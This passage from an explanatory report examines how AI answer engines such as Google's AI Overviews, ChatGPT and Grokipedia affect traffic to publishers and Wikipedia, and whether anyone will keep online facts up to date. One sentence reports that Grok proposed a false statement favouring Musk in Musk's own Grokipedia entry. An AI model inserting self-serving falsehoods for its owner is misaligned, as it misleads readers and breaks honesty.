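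Chan's model, in which too few visits reach publishers, gives the opposite result because it assumes that the platform undervalues future content. The models differ mostly in how far ahead they assume these companies look, and none of them measures this.

### Those who expect the firms to pay

Robert Thomson, the chief executive of News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, argues for payment as a seller: "There is a premium for premium journalism." According to an earlier Brookings article, OpenAI is reportedly paying News Corp $250 million over five years. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*, notes that Google says about 400 publishers have joined its licensing pilot for news. One of them is Axios, which had complained that Google no longer sends people to websites.

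Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) says that AI companies have a "direct interest" in the economic health of the content they depend on, but that the market doesn't yet reflect this. It also argues that publishers have more bargaining power than they use. Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, warned in an interview summarised in Slashdot's *Cloudflare CEO* that the web's content will collapse unless AI companies pay creators. His warning doesn't show that they will pay, and Cloudflare sells publishers the means to charge them.

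The deals show that some AI firms will pay for content, but not why. Thomson calls his method "wooing and suing", and The Economist's *Artificial Intelligence is killing the web. Can anything save it?* describes many such deals as backed by legal threats. A firm may be paying for fresh facts or to avoid a lawsuit. It may also be paying for an archive to use in training, which does nothing to keep the archive correct. For that reason, Peyronnet would tie the price of a licence to the flow of new content, though this might still reward new articles over corrections to old ones.

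### Those who expect the firms to do it themselves

Elon Musk is the best-known believer in keeping facts up to date without publishers. In October 2025 his company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its model Grok. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that Grok would take a page, such as a Wikipedia article, and rewrite it "to remove the falsehoods, correct the half truths and add the missing context". According to the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), each article has a note that Grok fact-checked it a given number of weeks ago.

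For some months, Grok typically accepted or rejected readers' suggested corrections in about three minutes. The decisions stopped on 24 April 2026. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found none accepted or rejected in the following three months. They also compared archived copies of about 480 articles from before and after that date and found no changes to the text. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, went public on 12 June, and its Grokipedia article still didn't mention the listing.

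xAI gave no reason. At the end of September, CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026), a Turkish report, said that Grok was checking some articles again and working through suggestions.

Software can do a lot of upkeep, but a company can switch it off for five months without telling anyone. Wikipedia's volunteers may drift away, but they are unlikely to all leave at once. Grokipedia also still used volunteers. People submitted about 42% of the suggested edits that DiResta and Robertson counted, and 13 of those people submitted nearly 40,000.

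It also matters which facts the software updates. Edits that Grok starts itself seem to follow the day's news and trending topics on X, Musk's social network, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. That pattern would leave out most ticket prices. An engine's owner also has a stake in some facts, though perhaps not in a restaurant's hygiene rating. The magazine reports that Grok proposed a false statement in Musk's favour for Musk's own entry.

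Musk described the method as having Grok "research the rest of the internet". Grok can find the Louvre's closing time this way, because the museum's page is right and Grok could use it instead of an old guide. But if Bouliane has stopped collecting information on how long the Berlin immigration office takes and nobody else has started, Grok can't find the current wait by searching.

### One company pays and its rivals benefit

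Suppose it costs $1,200 a year to keep a guide to Berlin's permit rules correct, and correct answers from it are worth a total of $1,500 a year to five answer engines of equal size. Each engine gains $300, so none will pay $1,200 alone. If the guide stays public, any engine can read the corrections that another has paid for.

Competing engines in Peyronnet's model have the same difficulty holding back. With the illustrative values used earlier, two engines together earn about 5% less in the long run than a single one would, five about a quarter less, and fifty nearly three quarters less. *Selective Response Strategies for GenAI* raises the same concern about declining to answer, since the user may ask a competing chatbot instead.

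xAI's upkeep of Grokipedia also benefited its competitors. In March 2026, before the freeze, the marketing-software firm Ahrefs found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode.

A company can prevent free riding by buying exclusive access, but that leaves everybody who uses another engine with the older page. A better reply is that engines have unequal shares of the market, not one-fiftieth each. If one engine had 90% of the users in the Berlin example, correct answers would be worth $1,350 to it, and it would pay for the guide even though its rivals would benefit for free. Peyronnet makes a similar point: when market shares are unequal, concentration matters more than the number of engines. By this argument, a dominant engine, the kind publishers complain about most, has the strongest reason to look after its sources.

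### Users may not notice

This view assumes that outdated answers hurt the company that gives them. People who find the Louvre closed when an answer engine said it was open will notice the error, but someone who reads a wrong attendance figure probably never will.

If users notice only one stale ticket price in a hundred, staleness puts about $20 a year at risk in the example with 100,000 questions a year. That is the cost of a single check, so checking is hardly worthwhile. With ten million questions a year, $2,000 would be at risk again and regular checks would pay. A company acting on this motive would keep the Louvre's prices correct and let a village museum's go out of date.

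The evidence that users are inattentive is suggestive at best. Agarwal and Sen removed AI Overviews from the search results of some of their roughly 1,000 volunteers for two weeks. Volunteers who kept the summaries didn't rate their searches as better or find information easier to get than those without them. If people can't tell whether the whole summary helps them, they may well miss one outdated line in it, though the experiment didn't test outdated answers.

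Grokipedia had an estimated 6.7 million visits in June, when it had not been updated for over a month. The title of Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April. Basically No One Noticed* (2026) is a little unfair, because contributors complained on Reddit and X that their suggestions were piling up. But ordinary readers had no reason to look at that queue. There is no comparable figure for visits before April, so some readers may have left.

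The motive is therefore strongest for facts that users soon discover for themselves, such as closing times, prices at the till and restaurant closures, which owners leave unreported. It is weak for the washing machine, because a buyer whose machine fails in its third year will blame the manufacturer and will have forgotten which chatbot recommended it.

### Why pay for what you can take?

Google can already read most of the web because sites that block its search crawler disappear from its results. It may therefore see no reason to pay for fresh pages, even if it needs them badly. Google has introduced a control that keeps a site out of its AI answers but not its search results, though Agarwal and Sen think it is unclear how using it would affect a site's ranking over time. OpenAI has less leverage over publishers because it never sent them many visitors, which may be partly why it was an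 early buyer of their content.

Google's pilot with 400 publishers counts against the objection, at least for news. Whether a company pays out of need or to calm regulators makes little difference to a newsroom in the year the money arrives. The motive matters later, because payments made to calm regulators could stop if the regulators lose interest.

Small sources have less bargaining power because, as Peyronnet observes, each adds so little to an engine's answers that its threat to leave is weak. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* calls it "inconceivable", for now, that blog owners, smaller newspapers or government agencies would each sign a licence with every large AI provider. This group includes Bouliane and most of the people who know local facts such as a village museum's opening hours.

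*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) argues that stronger legal rights wouldn't be enough. In its model, creators own their work outright but still earn too little to put in the effort that would be best for society, because a buyer with few competitors can hold the price down. The shortfall is worst for the most original creators, since the buyer prefers representative material. The model concerns creative work used for training, so it applies only loosely to facts such as ticket prices. But the first guide to publish a new price differs from all the others, and a buyer that favored agreement among sources would undervalue it.

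*Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (Taitler, Madmon and colleagues, 2025) models an AI company that can either use a publisher's data or hire outside experts to replace it. In one example, replacing all the data would cost the company 32% of what the whole audience is worth. If the publisher shares nothing, the company hires the experts and takes all the users. The publisher does better to share 68% of its data and even pay the company a small fee to take it, because hiring experts is then no longer worthwhile for the company and the publisher keeps 32% of the users.

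This will alarm publishers, but it won't necessarily make the information less accurate. If a company can cheaply replace Bouliane with people who phone the immigration office, he loses his income, but the information about permit rules stays correct. The information will get worse if the replacement only looks as good and neither the company nor its users can tell.

The usual proposal for small sources with little bargaining power is to negotiate together, which Peyronnet and Dai et al. both favour. This could raise the price they get, but Peyronnet notes that payments alone don't stop competing engines from taking too much.

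### Where the three views part

Those who expect decay, those who trust owners and those who trust the engine companies disagree on five points that evidence could settle:

1. *How many visits do answer engines take?* Google and the website owners disagree. Small losses would leave most guides in business and make the rest of the argument less urgent.

2. *Does upkeep follow visits?* *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* estimates lost visits to Wikipedia but not what they do to its content. Restaurants may carry on regardless, and volunteers may not.

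3. *Do today's stale answers come from stale sources?* If they don't, the engine companies have to fix the fault themselves, and paying maintainers won't cure it.

4. *Would money reach the maintainers?* A publisher can spend a licence fee on new articles, or on its shareholders, and leave the old pages as they are.

5. *Can software observe the facts itself?* It can reread a restaurant's website every hour, but a restaurant that has gone out of business may leave its website up for years.

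## How many visits answer engines take from their sources

Publishers report that Google now sends them far fewer readers, while Google reports that total clicks are stable. Traffic counts alone can't show how many visits AI answers take away, because people were also moving to video apps and chatbots while Google was introducing those answers. Comparisons of people, or pages, that are alike except for whether an AI answer appeared give better evidence.

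### Hiding AI Overviews from some users

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, made the cleanest comparison so far of Google searches with and without AI answers. They paid 1,065 Americans who used Google on a desktop computer to install a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks in early 2026. The extension randomly assigned 396 people to see Google unchanged, 374 to see results with the AI Overviews removed and the other results moved up, and 295 to get AI Mode for every search. More than 95% of the people with hidden Overviews said they had noticed no change or weren't sure, so they are unlikely to have changed their behaviour to suit the researchers.

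The trade site PPC Land reports the results of the June 2026 revision. An Overview appeared, or would have appeared, on about 41% of searches. On those searches, people who saw it clicked through to a website 0.37 times on average, compared with 0.62 times for people who didn't, or about 40% fewer. The share of searches that ended without any click rose from 54% to 73%. Clicks on advertisements didn't change.

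Searches that triggered no Overview serve as a check, since the extension had nothing to hide on them. In the April draft, people clicked 0.63 times per search in the normal group and 0.66 in the other, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Southern reports that the researchers swapped the groups after the two weeks, and that the effect then switched groups too.

Out of 100 searches, 41 show an Overview, and websites lose a quarter of a click for each one, or about 10 clicks in total. With Overviews, 100 searches of all kinds led to about 53 clicks. Without them there would have been about 63, so websites lost roughly one click in six. Adding up each person's clicks over the fortnight gives a slightly smaller loss, about one in seven, because the people with hidden Overviews happened to search a little less.

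Google argues that people ask more questions when they get AI answers, which could make up for fewer clicks per question. People with Overviews made about five more searches than the others, on an average of 98, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Even counting clicks from any extra searches, they made about 16 clicks per person on the affected searches instead of 23.5.

Websites lose visits from some kinds of search but not others. The table shows figures that PPC Land and Southern report from the revision. The examples are invented.

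| Kind of search | Example | Share of all searches | Overview appears on | Effect on clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | when does the Louvre close on Friday | 71% | 53% | large loss |
| Navigational | louvre official site | 18% | 15% | none measurable |
| Transactional | buy Louvre tickets | 12% | 6% | none measurable |

More than nine in ten Overviews therefore appeared on informational searches. The samples for the other two kinds of search were small, so a modest loss there could have been missed, but the pattern favors the Louvre and hurts Sortiraparis. A guide whose readers all arrive through informational Google searches would lose about a fifth of them (40% of the clicks on 53% of the searches). The invented ticket-price page described earlier broke even after losing about a third of its readers, so Overviews alone, at their frequency in early 2026, wouldn't have made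 it unprofitable, though they would have if every search leading to the page had triggered one.

Position on the page seems to matter as well. Google put the Overview at the top in more than 87% of cases, and in those cases the April draft reports 0.32 clicks per search with the Overview and 0.60 without it. When the Overview was lower down, clicks were practically the same either way. The highest-ranked ordinary result lost the most, dropping from 0.23 clicks per search to 0.12. But Google chose the positions, and it may put Overviews lower for questions where people want a website anyway, so the experiment doesn't prove that moving them down would bring the clicks back.

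It is harder to say how the effect will develop. In the podcast episode *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Agarwal and Sen told Seufert that people may learn to scroll past the Overview, which would return some visits to publishers. Google may also be heading towards something like AI Mode. Participants given AI Mode clicked 0.36 times per search, about a third less than people using ordinary Google. Many of them gave up or installed tools to get round it, so that figure describes those who kept using it.

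If Overviews appeared on 60% of searches instead of 41%, and their effect on each search stayed the same, the loss would be 15 clicks per 100 searches.

Radsch expects the loss to be worse on phones, which is plausible, but nobody used a phone in this experiment. The experiment also can't show what would have happened if Google had never built Overviews. Some people might have taken their questions to ChatGPT, which sends fewer visitors to websites than Google does. Google staff have made roughly this defence to Seufert, asking what else they could have done when chatbots threatened their business.

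### Were the lost clicks worth having?

Reid claims that AI answers mostly remove bounce clicks, in which somebody glances at a page and leaves. If so, hiding Overviews should bring those clicks back, and clicks in the group without Overviews should look worse on average.

According to Southern, Agarwal and Sen compared three things:

- whether people pressed the back button to return to Google, which about four in ten did in both groups
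- whether the visit ended within ten seconds and without any action on the page, which about 18% did in both groups
- how long people spent on the site, which didn't differ measurably

The second result is strong. Without Overviews, 100 affected searches led to 62 clicks, 25 more than with Overviews. If all 25 extra visits had been bounces, about half of the visits in that group would have ended within ten seconds. If only half of the 25 had been bounces, the share would still have been about 31%, but it stayed near 18%.

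These measures could miss a small difference, and time on a page is hard to measure. None of the three records whether a visitor bought something or subscribed. Google may have other evidence, but Reid hasn't published any. On the current evidence, the lost clicks look similar to the remaining ones, so a site that loses 20% of its search visitors should expect to lose about 20% of what search visitors brought in.

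### Wikipedia in English, German and French

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, by Mehrzad Khosravi and Hema Yoganarasimhan, examines how Overviews affected visits to Wikipedia. An experiment on a thousand people over a few weeks can't show that for any particular website. The paper relies on the order in which Google introduced Overviews. Americans got them by default in May 2024, but Google began to bring them to the European Union only in early 2025. English Wikipedia gets about 40% of its traffic from the United States, while the German and French editions have mostly European readers. All three have articles on the same subjects, so Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan matched about 500,000 English articles with their German versions and 531,000 with their French ones, and followed their monthly visits from search engines from December 2023 to December 2024.

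The method, called difference-in-differences, measures how much further search visits to English articles fell than visits to their versions in another language. In the German comparison, English articles averaged 4,222 search visits a month before May 2024 and 3,559 from May onwards, a drop of 15.7%. Visits to the German versions fell 10.8%, from 624 to 557, though their readers mostly had no Overviews. The English articles kept 84.3% of their visits and the German ones 89.2%. Dividing 84.3 by 89.2 gives about 94.5%, so the fall attributed to Overviews is 5.45%. The French comparison gives 4.82%.

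These figures, from the October 2026 revision, replace the widely repeated 15% of the paper's first version.

Even without Overviews, search visits to the German and French Wikipedias fell roughly two thirds as much as visits to English Wikipedia, perhaps partly because people look up less in summer. Simply comparing English Wikipedia before and after May 2024 would therefore have attributed three times as much of the decline to Overviews as this method does.

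Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan tested the result in several ways. When they reran the analysis as if Overviews had arrived in March 2024, they found no effect, as expected. But the gap between the English and the other editions already varied slightly from month to month before May. If later changes unrelated to Overviews were much more than a third as large as the largest of those variations, the estimate would be statistically indistinguishable from zero. A comparison with Japanese articles, which covers only the months before Overviews reached Japan in August 2024, gives a fall of 16.5%. They treat this as support only for the direction of the effect, since Japanese readers differ more from American ones. Google disputes the use of search referrals as a measure, according to *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026). Overviews fairly clearly reduced visits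 to Wikipedia, but the estimated loss of 5% is less certain, and the true figure could be 3% or 10%.

This is far below the 40% in the experiment mainly because it measures something else. The 40% is the loss on searches that show an Overview, while the 5% is the loss on all search visits to English Wikipedia, most of which come from outside the United States and some of which come from other search engines. The experiment's loss over all searches was about 16%. If that had applied to the 40% of Wikipedia's visitors who are American, and to the roughly 90% of them who use Google, English Wikipedia would have lost about 6%, which is close to the 5%.

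The match is partly luck. Wikipedia's loss should have been smaller because Overviews were less common in 2024 than in 2026, and because they cite Wikipedia more than almost any other site and some people follow those links. But Wikipedia's readers mostly come with informational questions, which should have made the loss larger.

A 5% loss for Wikipedia is about 100 million visits a month. The true loss may be greater, because Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan count only arrivals from search, and somebody who never arrives at one article doesn't click on to the next. They calculate that such visits would earn a site with advertising $9 to $31 per thousand page views, or 1 to 3 cents a visit. A hobbyist with 100,000 readers a year would lose between $45 and $155 a year from a 5% fall.

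### What ChatGPT sends, and what it replaces

Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, measured how often people who use ChatGPT or Google visit other websites. Their data cover the pages that American households opened on desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025, when OpenAI was extending ChatGPT's web search from paying subscribers to everyone. Users visited an outside website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Over the ten months, 74% of households that used ChatGPT made no recorded visit to an outside website from it, compared with 10% for Google.

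Some of this gap does not reflect lost visits. Someone who asks ChatGPT to shorten an email would not otherwise have opened a website, yet that session counts towards the 5.4% figure. The gap also narrows when counting visits instead of sessions. ChatGPT sent 168,111 visits over 409,133 sessions, or 41 per 100 sessions, while Google sent 51 per 100 queries. Few ChatGPT sessions led to a website, but those that did apparently led to several pages each. However, a session can include a dozen questions, so ChatGPT still sends a good deal fewer visits per question than Google.

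ChatGPT also sends people to different places than Google does. Ad-funded websites get a share of ChatGPT's referrals that is 27.5 percentage points smaller than their share of Google's, and social media's share is 15.7 points smaller. Reference sites' share is 13.1 points larger, and software tools, academic sites and developer sites also do better. Sites such as city guides and recipe blogs do worst. But ChatGPT's total referrals are small, and as Shi and colleagues point out, a site can rank high among ChatGPT's destinations and still lose readers overall if the same people stop using Google.

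Among 1,008 households that started using ChatGPT, searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo first rose by about nine a week and then fell. Between 20 and 30 weeks after starting, the households made about 14 fewer searches a week than before, a drop of 39%. But ChatGPT may not have caused these changes, because people choose when to start using it. Someone who begins a job hunt, for example, may start using ChatGPT and search Google much more in the same week, then do less of both after finding a job.

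Shi and colleagues therefore also looked at 5 February 2025, the day OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. Households that already used ChatGPT without an account got the feature on a date they hadn't chosen. Compared with households that used Google's Gemini chatbot, these ChatGPT households showed no overall change in ordinary searching. But the ChatGPT households that had searched little before made 3.7 fewer searches a week, a fall of 36%.

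There is reason to doubt that last result. The same households used ChatGPT only about a tenth of a session more per week, so each extra session would have had to replace about 34 searches. Sessions may have grown longer, but it is more likely that the two groups differed in some other way. Searches leading to online tools and to brands' own websites seemed to fall most, but those estimates are uncertain and depend on the statistical method.

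*The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025) shows the same slow shift in older data on 2,041 Americans who took up chatbots in 2022 and 2023, when the chatbots mostly couldn't search the web or link to it. Nothing changed for about five months, then their searches fell by 21.7%, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. Searches with question words like "how" and "when" fell sharply, but people kept using Google to find websites by name, much as they did in Agarwal and Sen's experiment.

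The losses were uneven. Traffic to the 500 largest websites didn't fall measurably. The millions of smallest sites, which together receive a quarter of all traffic, lost 41.8% of their traffic from these users. A site that one person runs alone, like Bouliane's, belongs to this group. The study found no significant effect on Wikipedia, but Stack Overflow lost visitors. Padilla and colleagues measure traffic by counting every request a browser makes, including those for advertisements, so the percentages don't exactly measure visits.

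It is hard to say how large this loss has become since then. Shi and colleagues cite an OpenAI statement from November 2026 that ChatGPT now handles a fifth as many web searches as Google. If all of those searches would otherwise have gone to Google, at 51 visits per 100 queries, websites would have lost about 10 visits for every 100 searches Google still handles, before subtracting the visits ChatGPT sends them. That is about as many as they lose to Overviews. It is an upper limit, because many questions people ask a chatbot would never have reached Google.

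### Clicks with and without a summary

In July 2025, Pew Research Center published an analysis of nearly 70,000 Google searches made by 900 American adults that March. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of the searches that showed an AI summary and 15% of those that didn't. They ended their browsing session after 26% of searches with a summary and 16% of those without. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages (2026)*, which analyses a month of browsing by a panel of 900, found that users clicked a source cited in the summary in about 1% of cases.

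Google called Pew's method flawed, and the criticism is reasonable, at least in principle. Pew compared searches that triggered a summary with searches that didn't, and people may click less on the first kind even without a summary.

When Agarwal and Sen hid the Overviews, people clicked an average of 0.61 times per search when there would have been an Overview and 0.66 times when there wouldn't. So differences between the questions explain only a little of the gap in clicks, and most of it comes from the summary. Pew's click rates are much lower for both kinds of search, probably because the two studies count searches differently, but the proportional drop is similar.

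Links inside AI answers may also bring some sites more visits than these averages suggest. One site that opted out of Google's AI features estimated that they had been sending it 21% of its clicks (Southern, 2026, *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*). The site may also have seen a lift in its ordinary listings after it opted out.

### What publishers report, and what else could explain it

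Publishers themselves report larger falls. Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, IGN and PCMag, told investors in November 2026 that visits from Google's unpaid results had fallen about 37% in the third quarter, after a fall of about 23% a year earlier. Together, the two falls cut those visits by about half. *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's pages appeared in Google's AI answers about 2.7 billion times, nearly ten times the number of clicks they received from Google Search. Ziff Davis's chief executive, Vivek Shah, said "we're not planning on a search recovery". USA TODAY Co.'s monthly visitors fell from 187 million to 161 million.

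The typical publisher may be doing less badly. *Measuring Google AI Overviews (2026)* reports a survey by the trade body Digital Content Next that found a median fall in Google referrals of 10% year on year over eight weeks in mid-2025. Twice as many publishers lost referrals as gained them. The 10% fall is much smaller than the 34% Axios gave for publishers in general, but the survey is older and covers only premium publishers. Rijo (2026) describes five French sites in *AI Overviews cut a French site's daily clicks from 750 to 400*. Daily clicks fell from 750 to 400 at one site and from about 80 to 25 at another, but two sites held steady.

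In 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views on Wikipedia were down roughly 8% on the year before. UCLA Anderson Review notes that the foundation blamed social media as well as generative AI. The 8% covers all page views, however people arrived, so it doesn't conflict with the 5% estimate for search visits. It also depends on how well Wikimedia detects the many bots that pretend to be human. When detection improves, the count of human page views falls even if people are reading as much as before.

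There is a stronger reason to doubt that AI answers explain the whole fall in visits to news sites. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI (2025)* separates visits that come from search from those by people who go straight to the site. Both kinds fell after May 2024. AI Overviews don't appear when somebody types in a newspaper's address, though the newspaper may in time lose some regular readers who would first have found it through search. The study also points to a drop in news traffic that began in early 2023, and to a change in Google's ranking in August 2024 that moved visits between sites for reasons unrelated to AI answers. Business Insider's search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and Overviews didn't exist for the first two of those three years.

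People's habits were changing too. Henner's point about younger readers who scroll instead of searching applies to recipes and travel tips at least as much as to encyclopedias, and Google's figures don't include travellers who watch a video about the Louvre instead. The marketing firm Seer Interactive found that even on searches without an AI answer, the click rate on ordinary results fell by 41% in a year, and nobody is sure why.

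A share of traffic can also mislead, because it depends on visits from other sources. People Inc., the magazine publisher, now gets 24% of its traffic from Google search, down from 54%, according to Digiday's *Publishers swap traffic angst for strategy in Q3 earnings*. Its Google visits fell by nearly three quarters if its other visits stayed the same, but by less than half if those doubled.

The experiment gives a rough idea of how much of a publisher's loss Overviews could explain. Websites lost about 47% of their clicks when an Overview was at the top of the page, and Ziff Davis lost about 51% over two years. So Overviews wouldn't quite explain the whole loss even if one had appeared at the top of every search that used to bring Ziff Davis a reader. Overviews may have taken more clicks by the autumn of 2026 than in January, and AI Mode and chatbots add to the loss. But a good part of Ziff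 Davis's loss probably had other causes, and the company's figures don't show how much.

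## Whether volunteers edit less when fewer people visit

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* estimates that AI Overviews cut English Wikipedia's visits from search by about 5%. Wikipedia doesn't earn money from ads or pay its editors, so this loss can harm upkeep mainly if fewer people volunteer or volunteers do less.

### From reader to editor

According to Henner, visits turn some readers into editors and others into donors, and they show existing editors that people read their work. These links are hard to measure. Henner reports that in April 2020, during the first pandemic lockdowns, page views on Wikimedia's sites rose 25% and new registrations rose 28%. That fits Henner's account, but people stuck at home also had more time to edit. Wagner and Jiang found a significant relationship between Wikipedia's readership and its number of contributors, according to Reeves, Świeczkowska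 and colleagues (2026). But edits also bring readers. Wiki Education (2020), which gets university students to improve Wikipedia articles, describes a study of about 3,300 articles that students expanded in autumn 2016. After the students had mostly stopped, those articles drew 12% more views than similar ones that no class had worked on. So when views and edits fall together, either could be causing the other.

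Losing donors probably matters less for upkeep. Donations pay for servers and software, not edits, so a shortfall would affect the articles slowly. It would still worry the Wikimedia Foundation, since Henner says almost all its revenue comes from individual donors, and the data services it sells to companies brought in only 1.8% of it in 2023–24.

Henner's own figures, which leave out known bots, suggest that editing can hold up for years while fewer people join:

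| | 2016 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page views a year | 194 billion | 192 billion | 177 billion |
| New accounts a month | 317,000 | 286,000 | 202,000 |
| Edits a month | 15.6 million | 21.6 million | 21.4 million |

Between 2021 and 2025, a period that includes the arrival of ChatGPT and AI Overviews, page views fell by 8% and new accounts by 29%, but edits fell by only 1%. The fall in page views explains roughly a quarter of the drop in new accounts since 2016. If new accounts had fallen in proportion to page views, there would still be about 289,000 a month. Part of the rest may be due to phones, which are awkward to edit on and now bring 74% of the traffic, up from 62%.

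The number of edits has stayed steady, but that could happen even if fewer people were checking the articles. One editor who commented on Henner's article pointed out that if the count covers all of Wikimedia's projects, it includes Wikidata, a database of facts that software can read. On Wikidata, one ordinary change often counts as several edits, and people make many edits with semi-automated tools.

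### When Chinese Wikipedia lost its mainland readers

The cleanest evidence that editors care about the size of their audience comes from 2005. On 19 October that year, the Chinese government blocked Wikipedia in mainland China without warning or explanation. Two earlier blocks had lasted only days, but this one lasted almost a year. People in Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and elsewhere could still read and edit Chinese Wikipedia, but the mainlanders were gone.

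Zhang and Zhu (2011), in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, found that editors whom the government had not blocked reduced their contributions by 42.8% on average. According to the working-paper version, *Group Size and Incentive to Contribute* (2007), they counted the characters each registered editor added and deleted each week. They then compared the weeks before the block with those after 31 October, by which time Chinese Wikipedians understood that it was permanent. They excluded administrators and bots because these accounts edit differently.

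Economists would have expected the opposite. In the usual theory of public goods, people contribute less in a large group because they can rely on others, so the editors who remained should have done more. Zhang and Zhu's explanation is that a person contributes when

w + U′ + V ≥ c

c is what a contributor gives up to contribute, w is the pleasure of giving regardless of who benefits, and U′ is what the contributor gains from having a better encyclopedia to use. V is the social benefit, such as recognition, and it grows with the number of people in the group. When the group shrinks, V falls but U′ rises, because each addition matters more to an encyclopedia with fewer writers. The 42.8% drop implies that V fell by more than U′ rose. As the model predicts, the editors who valued social recognition most cut back most.

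The case applies only partly to AI answers, because the block took away fellow editors as well as readers, while an AI Overview takes away only readers. In *Shocking the Crowd*, Zhang, Livneh and colleagues (2017) compared articles affected by the same block and found that activity fell further on those that lost a larger share of their editors. That suggests fellow editors matter, but articles with many mainland editors probably had many mainland readers too, so the effects of the two losses are hard to separate.

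The block was also sudden and hard to miss. Chinese Wikipedia put a link to a status page at the top of its home page the day after it began. Editors of English Wikipedia are unlikely to notice that 5% of search visits have gone, so the loss is unlikely to discourage them. Besides, V depends on how many people benefit, and somebody who reads a Wikipedia fact in an AI answer still benefits. Henner thinks Wikipedia's content probably reaches more people than ever, but that editors don't feel it. If that is right, an answer engine that showed editors how often it used their articles might restore some of their motivation without sending any visits.

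Character counts also reflect new writing more than upkeep. Replacing a museum director's name changes a dozen or two characters, while a new article adds thousands. Editors could have stopped writing articles but kept correcting names, and those corrections would barely affect the 42.8% figure.

Chinese Wikipedia survived the block. The number of new contributors dropped at first but soon grew faster than before, which Zhang and Zhu attribute to the publicity. The project was three years old and still growing quickly, so it could replace discouraged editors, which an encyclopedia with a declining number of new accounts may not be able to do.

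### Editing since ChatGPT

More than 600,000 people a month edit Wikipedia at least once from an account, about 45% of them in English, according to Pew Research Center's *Wikipedia at 25: What the data tells us* (2026). Approved bots make nearly 40% of the edits, including updates to statistics and repairs to broken links, and will keep doing so however few people read the result. Many of the most heavily edited English articles are lists that need constant correction. The list of personnel at the wrestling company WWE has the most revisions, more than 59,000, and the list of current fighters in the UFC, a martial arts league, is also near the top. Fans evidently like this work, but that doesn't help subjects without fans.

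The monthly count doesn't show whether the number of editors is falling. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) looked for a change after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, using data on twelve language editions from January 2021 to January 2024. Six were in languages of countries where people could use ChatGPT, and six were in languages such as Farsi and Vietnamese, whose speakers mostly couldn't for most of that time. The study found no significant change in the number of edits or editors on English Wikipedia. In other editions, edits rose by 24% in Arabic and fell by 22% in Urdu. The steepest fall was in Uzbek, one of the six languages in the group without access to ChatGPT.

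The finding of no significant fall in edits to English Wikipedia doesn't rule out a decline. The published figures imply that the result is compatible with anything from a 9% fall to a 21% rise. Views of English Wikipedia also rose by about 7.5% over the same period, so the data can't show what editors do when readers leave.

In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) tested whether views and edits fell more for the Wikipedia articles that ChatGPT should be best able to replace. They took about 2,200 popular English articles created since January 2020, asked GPT-3.5, the model most ChatGPT users had in 2023, to write an encyclopedia article under each title, and scored how closely its version resembled Wikipedia's. Among articles up to six months old, those that ChatGPT could imitate well lost about 29,000 views and seven edits a month relative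 to the others after ChatGPT's release, though the margin of error for edits just includes zero. For articles older than ten months, the difference in edits was close to zero.

Views and edits hardly changed for the articles that ChatGPT could imitate but rose for the others, which opened the gap. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so the other group probably includes many articles on later events, which attract editors for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. The lack of an effect on older articles is the more useful finding about upkeep, since new articles have had less time to become outdated.

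Reeves and colleagues studied the subject again in September 2026, using almost 25 years of edits to English Wikipedia, up to July 2025. By their count, monthly edits to articles have fallen by 55% since a peak around 2007, and the number of people making them has fallen by 69%. The average editor therefore makes about 44% more edits than in 2007. Edits to policy discussions have fallen further, by 78%.

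They also tested whether ChatGPT changed these trends. Immediately after its release, edits to the pages where Wikipedians set policy fell by 22% relative to article edits, and edits to the discussions behind those pages fell by 25%. On the talk pages attached to articles, where people often suggest corrections, edits rose by 11% relative to article edits, though the number of editors there fell by 8%. None of these shifts became a lasting trend. Because edits were measured relative to article edits, the results don't show whether article editing fell, and the drop on the policy pages could equally mean that people were editing articles more.

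*When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) summarizes the research on ChatGPT's effects on Wikipedia editing as "muted". That description fits the findings, but the data on twelve languages end in January 2024 and those of Lyu and colleagues in November 2023, months before Google began showing AI Overviews to ordinary users.

AI may also be keeping the number of edits up. In interviews for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025), experienced editors said chatbots helped them take on subjects they would otherwise have left alone, and newcomers said chatbots encouraged them to contribute. These accounts mostly concern writing new material, and English Wikipedia decided in March 2026 to bar AI-written content.

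The growing reliance on a small core of editors matters more for some facts than for others. A dedicated editor can update the population of a thousand towns from a census table, but can't know that a village museum has closed unless a local newspaper or a resident reports it. Wikipedia loses passing readers who know a single fact like this when they use an answer engine instead of visiting the site, and the total number of edits is a poor guide to how many of them still visit.

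### Stack Overflow and Reddit

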